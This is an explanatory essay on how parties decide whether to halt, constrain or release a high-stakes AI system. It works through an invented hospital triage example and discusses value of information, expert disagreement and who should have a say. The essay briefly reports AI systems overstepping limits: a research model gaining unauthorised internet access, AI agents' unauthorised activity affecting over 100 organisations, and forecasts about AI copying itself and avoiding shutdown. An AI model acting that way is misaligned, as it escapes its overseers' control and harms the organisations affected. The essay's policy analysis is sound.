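# Deciding together whether to halt, constrain or release a high-stakes AI system

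## The three options, the parties and an example

Collective decision-making about high-stakes AI is the problem of how parties with different interests decide whether to halt, constrain or release an AI system that might do serious harm, when nobody knows how likely that harm is. The harm could be to one patient whom a medical system misjudges, or to a whole country's computer networks. Work on the problem draws on risk management, decision theory (how to choose when outcomes are uncertain) and social choice theory (how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision).

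The usual outline comes from risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a loop in which a developer estimates the risk, compares it with criteria it fixed beforehand, and goes ahead if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses again, holds the system back, or recalls it from the market. The loop does not specify who decides what counts as acceptable. It also starts rather late. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) places the first collective decision earlier, when the question is whether anyone should build or use an AI system for the purpose at all.

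### Halt, constrain, release

Halting a system means declining to develop it, deploy it or keep using it, temporarily or permanently. The most complete halt happens before any engineering begins. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of digital phrenology, software that supposedly infers a person's character from their physical features, where people may object to any version, however accurate.

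Developers more often halt temporarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted closer to release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September the company held back an update called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered not good enough at "staying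 within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later.

Constraining a system means allowing it only with limits on its users, uses, autonomy or scale. OpenAI, for example, paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained internet access that it should not have had, then resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Blocking access limited the models' autonomy. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, which is a limit on use. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) notes that this wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for significantly more powerful models.

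A developer can limit scale by starting with a few customers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that a developer first serve a small, selected group of deployers from its own servers, where it can update or shut down every copy with little disruption if something goes wrong. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the term "structured access" for the general practice of letting people reach the system only through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw permission.

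To release a system is to make it available for its full intended use. The developer can run the model itself and give the public access through a website or an API (a connection through which other programs use the model). Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt a copy. The developer can later shut off access to a model it runs itself, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

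DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its downloadable models, adopted a policy in December 2026 that treats the two channels separately. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is weaker than the strongest downloadable model already available. A model that matches or beats that one needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in a risk area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek will not publish its weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. The company also plans to test candidates for download with its online service's protections switched off because, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains, filters on a company's own website do not necessarily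 carry over to a copy that runs elsewhere.

Halt, constrain and release have no sharp boundaries between them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Where "release" begins on that scale depends on what someone wants the system for. If DeepSeek approves a model for its website but not for download, the model is released for a person who wants a chatbot but fairly tightly constrained for a firm that wants to run it on its own machines.

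Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went through all three options in a few weeks of June 2026. Days after Anthropic unveiled them, a directive from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using them. This was formally a limit on users, but Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, which is a halt. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

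Halting a system's public release does not necessarily halt its use. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make that decision. "Halt", "constrain" and "release" therefore each cover a range on a scale, and anyone who asks people to choose among them has to state which limits apply, to whom and for how long. Otherwise two people can both vote for "constrain" and mean different things.

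### Developers, deployers and affected people

Developers build a system, deployers put it to use, and affected people bear its effects whether or not they use it. A stakeholder is anyone in these groups. This definition is broad, like that of Bachmann and colleagues, who include every affected actor and often the public at large. Roles can overlap. OpenAI builds its models and also runs ChatGPT, and a nurse who works with a hospital's AI system may later be a patient there.

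Release typically brings a developer revenue and users and helps it keep up with competitors, while a halt means losing time. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence about what a delay costs, but it suggests that investors need not treat caution as a pure loss. If a released system fails, the developer can lose customers and reputation, and perhaps face legal claims. The developer usually knows the most about the system, including the test results, the near misses and the safeguards that do not quite work. Outsiders largely depend on the developer's invitation to see this information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic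 asked it to. In a separate pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Deployers gain cheaper or better work, and sometimes independence. Exame mentions firms that chose Chinese models because they could run them on their own infrastructure, combine suppliers and adapt the models to their needs. A rule that keeps the weights private would hurt those firms even if it didn't affect ordinary users of the website. Deployers also have to pay for staff training and checking, and they take the blame when something goes wrong on their premises. A deployer knows its own setting, for example that the night shift is rushed or that everyone fills in a certain form wrongly, but it may know very little about how the system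 it bought works.

The people affected may get faster treatment or a cheaper service, or nothing at all. They can also suffer the worst of a failure, since one that loses a company money can kill a patient. They know best what the harm would mean to them, but often know least about whether an AI system played any part in it. By late October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). An organisation can be among those told without ever having bought anything from OpenAI.

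### Beliefs, preferences and kinds of uncertainty

Two people can oppose a release for unrelated reasons. One thinks the system will probably fail. The other thinks failure is unlikely but would be so terrible that no convenience could justify the chance. The first objection rests on a belief about how likely harm is, while the second rests on a preference about how bad the harm would be and what would justify risking it.

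Public arguments about AI tend to mix beliefs with preferences. When Amodei rejects a general stop to AI development, he states a belief that AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which expresses both a preference between outcomes and a belief that those states would build it if others stopped. Someone who disagrees with him could be disputing any of these points, and a simple "for" or "against" would not show which.

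Technical definitions of risk contain the same mixture. Ziosi and colleagues compare two international standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety and ISO 31000 on organisations in general. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and counts opportunities as well as damage. Probability is a matter of belief, while severity is partly a matter of fact (how many people are hurt, and how badly) and partly a judgement of how much each injury matters. Under ISO 31000, somebody must also first decide whose objectives count.

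Elicitation is a structured way of finding out what people prefer or believe. Answers to a question such as "should this system go ahead?" mix the two, so a careful interviewer asks separately how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. The right people to ask may also differ, because engineers and safety specialists are better placed to estimate how often a system will fail but have no obvious advantage in judging how much pain or delay another person should put up with.

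How much probabilities can help depends on the kind of uncertainty. A hospital that has used the same infusion pump for years can estimate its failure rate reasonably well from past failures. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. Much of advanced AI involves deep uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues observe that there is no relevant historical record of humans losing control over an AI system, and that a single risk may consist of several interacting scenarios with no dominant one to measure.

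Disagreement about values is different. Two people may accept the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a death and still differ over whether quicker care for everyone else is worth that risk. Better statistics would not obviously lead them to agree, and there is evidence on this point too.

When people have probabilities, the standard way to compare options is by expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A bet that pays 10 with probability one half and otherwise loses 4 has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.

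### The hospital example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital is considering an AI system for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The system either is sound or has a hidden fault that would lead it to rank some very sick people too low. Nobody can tell which before the decision. The hospital can halt the system and carry on without it, constrain it to making suggestions that staff check, or release it to sort patients without that check.

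Each cell below gives one party's payoff, first if the system is sound and then if it is faulty. Zero means no change from today.

| Party | Halt (sound / faulty) | Constrain (sound / faulty) | Release (sound / faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 / 0 | 30 / −10 | 100 / −200 |
| Patients | 0 / 0 | 30 / −10 | 100 / −1000 |
| Hospital | 0 / 0 | −20 / −20 | 40 / −450 |

The developer and the patients have identical payoffs except when a faulty system goes into full use, in which case the developer loses 200 and the patients lose 1000. The hospital loses 20 if the system is constrained, whether or not there is a fault, because it pays for the staff time that checking takes while the benefits go to others.

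Now suppose that everyone accepts a 10% chance of a fault. For patients, release has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1000) = 90 − 100 = −10. Constraining gives them 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−10) = 26. The same sum for each party gives:

| Party | Halt | Constrain | Release | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 26 | 70 | Release |
| Patients | 0 | 26 | −10 | Constrain |
| Hospital | 0 | −20 | −9 | Halt |

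All three parties share the same belief and use the same method, but each chooses a different option. None of them has made a mistake; they differ only in how the outcomes would affect them. The probability still matters, because at a 5% chance of a fault the same arithmetic would lead all three to choose release.

The example is simpler than real life. It assumes that the parties agree on a single probability. Under deep uncertainty they might have only a range of probabilities, or none at all, and other rules for choosing would then apply. The example also treats "patients" as one party with one payoff, although the people a sound system helps may not be the same people a faulty one harms.

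Adding up the columns is valid only if one point means the same for everybody, so that a gain to the developer can make up for an equal loss to a patient. On that assumption, halt scores 0, constrain scores 26 + 26 − 20 = 32, and release scores 70 − 10 − 9 = 51. Release has the highest total, so it would be chosen against the wishes of both the patients and the hospital. Nothing in the table justifies the assumption, which is questioned later.

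## Why more information does not settle the choice

The three parties in the hospital example agreed on a 10% chance of a fault and still chose three different options. Whether learning more about the system would end the dispute depends on how far new information could move that estimate, and on the probability at which each party would choose differently.

### Where each party switches

If p is the chance that the triage system has the hidden fault, then for patients, constraining the system has an expected value of 30(1 − p) − 10p = 30 − 40p, and releasing it has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p. Patients prefer release when p is below 70/1060, or about 0.066, and constraint when p is between that and 0.75. Above 0.75, 30 − 40p is negative, so they prefer having no system.

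The developer gets the same 30 − 40p from constraint but 100 − 300p from release, so it switches from release to constraint when p reaches 70/260, about 0.27, and from constraint to halting when p reaches 0.75. The hospital never chooses constraint, because staff checks always lower its payoff by 20, while halting leaves it at zero. Release gives it 40 − 490p, so it switches directly from release to halting when p reaches 40/490, about 0.082.

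| Chance of a fault | Developer | Patients | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.066 | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.066 to 0.082 | Release | Constrain | Release |
| 0.082 to 0.27 | Release | Constrain | Halt |
| 0.27 to 0.75 | Constrain | Constrain | Halt |
| Above 0.75 | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The parties agree on what to do when p is near either end of the scale. Across the middle, which is more than two thirds of the scale, they could agree on the exact value of p and still prefer different decisions. The payoffs determine how wide that middle is. If a liability rule raised the developer's loss from releasing a faulty system to 1000, the developer would switch decisions at the same value of p as the patients, and the dispute would narrow even though no one had learned anything new about the system.

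### What a test is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected value of choosing after you see it, minus the expected value of choosing now. It is zero when no possible result would change your choice.

Suppose the hospital can test the system on old cases before it decides. The test catches 80% of faulty systems and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. With a 10% fault rate, 100 of every 1,000 systems are faulty, and 80 of those fail the test while 20 pass. Of the 900 sound systems, 90 fail and 810 pass. The chance of a fault is therefore 20/830, or 0.024, after a pass and 80/170, or 0.47, after a failure. After a pass, all three parties prefer release. After a failure, the developer switches to constraint, which the patients already preferred, and the hospital still wants to halt.

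Without the test, the patients' best option is constraint, with an expected value of 26. With it, they would release after a pass and constrain after a failure, for an expected value of 0.81 × 100 + 0.02 × (−1000) + 0.09 × 30 + 0.08 × (−10) = 62.9. The test is therefore worth 36.9 to them. The same calculation gives 23.4 for the hospital and only 8.9 for the developer. These figures assume that each party could act on the result by itself, which it can't. The parties can disagree about whether to test as well as about what to do with the system. If testing delayed the launch and the delay reduced the developer's expected value by 15 points, the developer would do better to skip the test, even though the patients value it at more than twice that amount.

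A weaker test might catch 40% of faults and raise a false alarm for 20% of sound systems. The chance of a fault is then 0.077 after a pass and 0.18 after a failure. Patients want constraint in both cases, since even 0.077 is above their switching point of 0.066, and the developer wants release in both cases. The test provides real information about the system, but it has no value to either group because it changes neither's choice. The hospital gains a little (1.8) because its switching point of 0.082 is just above 0.077. After a pass, it joins the developer in wanting release, and the patients are outnumbered, though they have made no mistake in still wanting constraint.

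How much a test result should change people's minds depends on how differently sound and faulty systems perform on the test. If patients start from a 10% chance of a fault, a pass would persuade them to favour release only if it were at least about 1.6 times as likely from a sound system as from a faulty one. This ratio is 4.5 for the strong test and 1.3 for the weak one. For everyone to favour halting, a failure would have to be 27 times as likely from a faulty system as from a sound one, but on the strong test it is only 8 times as likely. Two failures on the strong test would be enough, because they would raise the chance of a fault to 0.88, but only if the second test were independent of the first. A rerun on the same old cases would not be independent.

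The argument so far applies only to people whose choice depends on p. Suppose a patient's relative thinks no machine should help decide who is seen first. She counts both constraint and release as losses whether or not the system is sound, so she wants to halt at every value of p, and even a perfect test would have no value to her. People who object to digital phrenology as such are in the same position.

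### How much evidence is enough

In a real test, someone has to decide how many misranked patients count as a failure, and a stricter cutoff catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence "inductive risk". Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is the classic statement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

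Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that people expect different decisions from an emergency room and a criminal court even where the error rates are the same, because the errors do different damage. An emergency room accepts a great many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go so as to convict fewer innocent ones.

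The switching points in the hospital example illustrate this. If patients release a faulty system that they could have constrained, they lose 990 (they get −1000 instead of −10). If they constrain a sound one, they lose 70 (30 instead of 100). Their switching point is the loss from needless caution divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 70/1060, or 0.066 as before. For the developer the two losses are 190 and 70, which gives 0.27. Patients therefore need to be about 93% sure that the system is sound before they accept release, while the developer needs to be only about 73% sure. The two can disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, and each can be right given its own losses.

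Douglas's main example shows how early in the work such judgements arise. In a study finished in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, kept a fourth group as a control, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of scientists re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous, which could lead to needless regulation, while one who calls them all healthy makes it look safer, and regulation may end up too weak. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s made dioxin look safer, and the state of Maine loosened its water-quality standards as a result. An engineer reviewing the triage system's borderline rankings is in much the same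 position as the pathologist.

Douglas argues that experts do not avoid value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others. If the engineer says "0.47" instead of "faulty", someone must first judge whether that estimate is reliable enough to use, which again requires weighing the consequences of error. The 0.47 rests on the figures of 80% and 10%, which somebody had to get from old cases after deciding which cases to count. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics that his version of the argument fails as it stands, but rebuilds its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

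Even if Douglas is right, the reply still has some force. Values can enter an estimate without changing it much. A reported estimate of 0.47 is also more useful in practice than a verdict of "faulty", because each party can compare it with its own switching point.

### When research feeds the dispute

The hospital example leaves out that the parties to most public controversies rely on different studies. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research can worsen a controversy for this reason. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". A complex problem generates so many well-founded facts that nobody can combine them into one complete picture, so everyone has to select. People with different values can each put together a scientifically respectable case, and a new study gives all of them more to choose from.

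One of his cases is an experiment to measure global warming by timing sound waves as they crossed the ocean. Oceanographers wanted to run it, but biologists and environmentalists feared it would harm whales and other marine mammals. The US National Research Council studied the matter to resolve it, but could neither confirm nor rule out harm. The oceanographers took the report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as proof that they were right to object. In the terms used above, the report left p somewhere in the middle, between the switching points the two groups already had.

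Sarewitz also thinks that scientific training and values tend to go together. When two Berkeley researchers reported in 2001 that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties, a genetic engineer called the work worthless because of flaws in the laboratory technique. An ecologist who studies how genes move between plant populations also saw flaws, but thought half of the paper was well supported and its implications were important. Neither needed to be dishonest or paid to take a side. If this is right, a panel of experts with no financial interests can still lean one way because of its members' fields.

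Sarewitz compares environmental disputes to the US presidential election of 2000, which was decided in Florida by a certified margin of 537 votes. The count had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to contain too many votes or none. In principle, simple arithmetic could identify the winner, but an unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots one accepted as valid. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and Sarewitz argues that no team of statisticians and engineers could have done so as quickly or with as much public acceptance. He concludes that his own field, environmental politics, would do better to bring the hidden conflicts over values into the open and deal with them politically.

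His cases are all controversies that had already dragged on, so we can't use them to estimate how often a study ends an argument. But they do make it hard to believe that research always leads people to agree.

### What counts as safe

The example also assumes that everybody knows what a fault is. In it, a faulty system ranks some very sick people too low, but the example doesn't define "too low". If a patient with chest pain waits twenty minutes longer than she should have, her family may call it a failure while the hospital considers it a tolerable delay. Until someone defines "too low", "catches 80% of faults" has no definite meaning.

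Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most debate about safe AI is vague in this way, and that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard of acceptable behaviour exists but the system or its designer doesn't yet know it, from normative indeterminacy, where the people concerned have not agreed on any standard. More data could help with the first, but in the second there is not yet a standard for the data to reveal. For example, more records of past triage decisions would show how nurses ranked patients, but not how much longer it is fair to make one patient wait so that ten others are treated sooner.

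The term "hard choices" in the title comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for choices between options that are on a par. Such options matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang had a single person in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups of stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, where settling on a common measure is already a political act. They want developers to give people ways to object to the definition itself, and to treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need changing.

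A test result will persuade only people who accept the definition behind it. Any team can write down a definition, for instance that the system is faulty if it makes more than one critically ill patient in a thousand wait over ten minutes, and formal testing works well from then on. But the family of the one patient who waits longer can still ask who chose the number.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

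So far the disputes have been mostly about values and definitions. Evidence and argument might do more to resolve disagreements about a probability. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful test of this, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

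The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were domain experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

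At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments they heard during the project. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer to one of the top questions should close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. Popular subjects such as AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. Rosenberg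 and colleagues add that nobody should expect a single question to narrow the gap much, because if such a question existed, the two groups would already disagree less.

The institute's "value of information" differs a little from the one used for the hospital. It measures how far an answer would move a forecast, regardless of what anyone would then do. In a worked case from the study's data package, FRI describes a forecaster, Eve, who gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance. She would still give it 3% if a large cyberattack had killed or injured a hundred people before 2030, so the question of whether such an attack will happen has zero value for her. The patients with the weak test did change their estimate, but the information was worth nothing to them because the change was too small to affect their choice.

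Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). They were also fairly close on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Very little that happens by 2030 bears directly on which starting point is better.

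A gap this large can lead people to different decisions even when they want the same things. To illustrate, if both groups had the patients' payoffs from the hospital example, someone who put the chance of a fault at 0.12% would release the system, and someone who put it at 20% would constrain it. Closing 5% of the gap would still leave them on opposite sides of the 6.6% threshold between those choices.

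The study had only twenty-two participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how a more ordinary group would react. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and some participants may well have changed their views since. But an earlier, separate tournament had much the same outcome. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

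### When evidence does change minds

One could object that these people were unusually well informed and had already heard most of the arguments. People less familiar with the arguments do change their views. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of highly advanced AI, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results for the 89 people whose answers could be matched. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

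Most of the change in estimates came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimate and two lowered it. In total, 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the event caused them to diverge.

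This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys, and some may have given a higher number to be polite. One of the two researchers was the speaker. A change measured over a single evening may not last, and a persuasive talk can also move people in the wrong direction. But the pattern by familiarity is believable, and it fits the forecasters' lack of movement, because information has the most effect on people who haven't already had it. Opinion also shifts in deliberative polls, where the participants are a random sample and hear from more than one side.

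Specialists may also have room for this kind of learning. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who made up only about one in ten of those contacted. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, with AI seen either as a controllable tool or as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some of these respondents might worry more if they knew the argument. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, so we can't tell from the survey whether the concern or the familiarity came first.

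The kind of evidence matters as well. The sceptics in the forecasting study were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations.

Evidence is likely to change a decision when the objection rests on a belief, the people concerned accept the definition behind the test, and some possible result would shift that belief enough to change their choice. It helps to separate the argument's premises before paying for a study. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A test can bear on the factual and causal premises, but the definitional and moral ones need discussion or a vote.

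More simply, the hospital could ask each party, before running any test, what it would want after a pass and after a failure. With the weak test, the patients would answer "constrain" both times. Everyone would then know that a pass would not change the patients' minds, and the money might be better spent on a stronger test or on cheaper staff checks.

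## Who has a say, and how much each interest weighs

The hospital example includes three parties and gives them equal weight. Someone had to choose the parties and their weights, and either choice can change the outcome. The list leaves out ambulance crews, people at the next hospital (whose waiting room may fill up if this one slows down), and everyone who will fall ill five years from now.

### Tests for having a say

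The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Justinian's law code and much of its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also raised doubts about it. Schools and zoning affect different people in the same city, so the electorate would have to change from issue to issue. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had also told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

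Whom a decision affects depends partly on what gets decided. If a hospital halts its AI triage system, its patients carry on as before, but if it releases the system, some of them will wait longer and others less. Nobody can list the people affected until the decision has been made, which is too late to use the list to settle who gets a say. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, therefore counts everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. By Fung and Gray's account, this leads him to give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, says that in an ideal world it would be justifiable to put no limit on who gets a vote.

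One option is to give a say to the people a decision will probably affect. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) lists this reading between "actually" and "possibly" affected. It suits a hospital, which knows roughly who will use it, but is much less useful to a developer that is about to publish a model's weights and can't know who will download them. Even a well-meant project can affect people nobody had in mind. Fung and Gray retell how the Gates Foundation spent some $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. AIDS deaths fell, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply, and some critics argue that the better-paid AIDS work had drawn doctors away from primary care. An initial list of affected people would probably have included AIDS patients but not women in labour.

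The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people who are subject to a decision, usually because it legally binds them or because someone can force them to comply. This is narrower and easier to apply. It includes the nurses whom the hospital orders to follow the system's rankings, but not the developer's shareholders. It also leaves out the organisations that OpenAI contacted about its agents' unauthorised activity, though they plainly have a complaint. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), concludes that neither principle fits every case. Fung and Gray report Valentini's own example, the Brexit referendum, in which she could not vote because she lived in Britain but was not a citizen. She thinks she deserved some say because she helped to sustain the country's shared institutions, and not simply because the result affected her.

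A third test is whether a person bears a risk, even if no harm follows. In Fung and Gray's volume, Melissa Lane uses both harm and the risk of harm to identify the people whom climate change affects most. By this test, a patient whom a faulty triage system happened to rank correctly still had a claim to be heard. But the test is biased because it counts only the people a system endangers. It would exclude a patient who would have been seen sooner if the hospital had not halted a sound system.

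In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing how something works gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. They accept that experts will have more influence in discussion, as long as they gain it by persuading voters with reasons. They make an exception where everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in how much they know. Estimating the chance of a fault in an AI system comes close to that exception, unlike choosing whether to release or constrain it.

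### People who cannot attend

An unconscious patient has as much at stake as anyone but can't fill in a questionnaire. For such cases, Brighouse and Fleurbaey return to what they see as a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves when they can. If they can only partly do so, they should get power in proportion to their competence, and the rest should go to whichever trustee is most likely to take correct account of their interests.

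Different kinds of decisions can call for different trustees. Parents usually judge their child's short-term interests well, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give them extra votes in elections, because they doubt that parents have special insight into the child's long-term political interests. By the same reasoning, the next of kin may be the right person to ask about an unconscious patient's treatment, while a group of former patients might be better placed to speak about the hospital's triage system.

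They would rely on the electorate as a whole to represent future generations. They think it would be insulting, and possibly self-fulfilling, to build institutions on the assumption that people without children don't care about the future. This seems optimistic, because voters can care about people in 2100 and still put their own waiting times first, and people in 2100 can't object when the decision is made.

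Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving out distant generations does not breach the all-affected principle, because we can't affect them. Such claims usually rest on the idea that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children. People living several generations after a decision would then not have existed without it, so it can't have made them worse off. This saves the principle, but has the troubling implication that a decision that ruined the world two centuries from now would affect nobody alive then. The argument also doesn't apply to people born next year.

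People abroad can speak for themselves, but they usually have no vote. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that national democracies gave everyone the vote very late in their history, after they had limited arbitrary rule and made rulers accountable to others. People abroad could likewise get something short of a vote, such as a right to be told about a release or a requirement that the developer study its effects on them. Within a country, the law can go much further. Indian law requires 80% of affected families to consent before some land is acquired for private companies, as Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*. That works because a plot of land has boundaries, so officials can list the families who live on it.

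AI researchers who can't reach the affected people often use proxies. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues found many examples in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), for which they reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Some projects used human stand-ins, such as educators who played children to help design a robot and actors who played patients for a health counselling bot. A stand-in may be wrong about the people she speaks for, and those people may disagree with one another. One interviewee recruited company employees from the relevant demographic group, but admitted that people who work at a technology company are unusual in other ways.

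Other projects put user researchers between the participants and the engineers. They can explain the technology and translate in both directions, but they also decide whose remarks reach the engineers. An engineer on one project reported hardly talking to the participants.

The third kind of proxy is a model trained on a person's choices to vote on her behalf. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a participant whose model would keep voting on how to allocate resources for an unspecified time, even if her preferences changed. In one resource-allocation project, many participants' priorities did change greatly during the process. A participant might begin by thinking only about resources near her own home, then wonder, as she compared cases, whether poverty should count for more. A model trained on her early answers would still vote to favour her neighbourhood.

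### Equal weights and stakes

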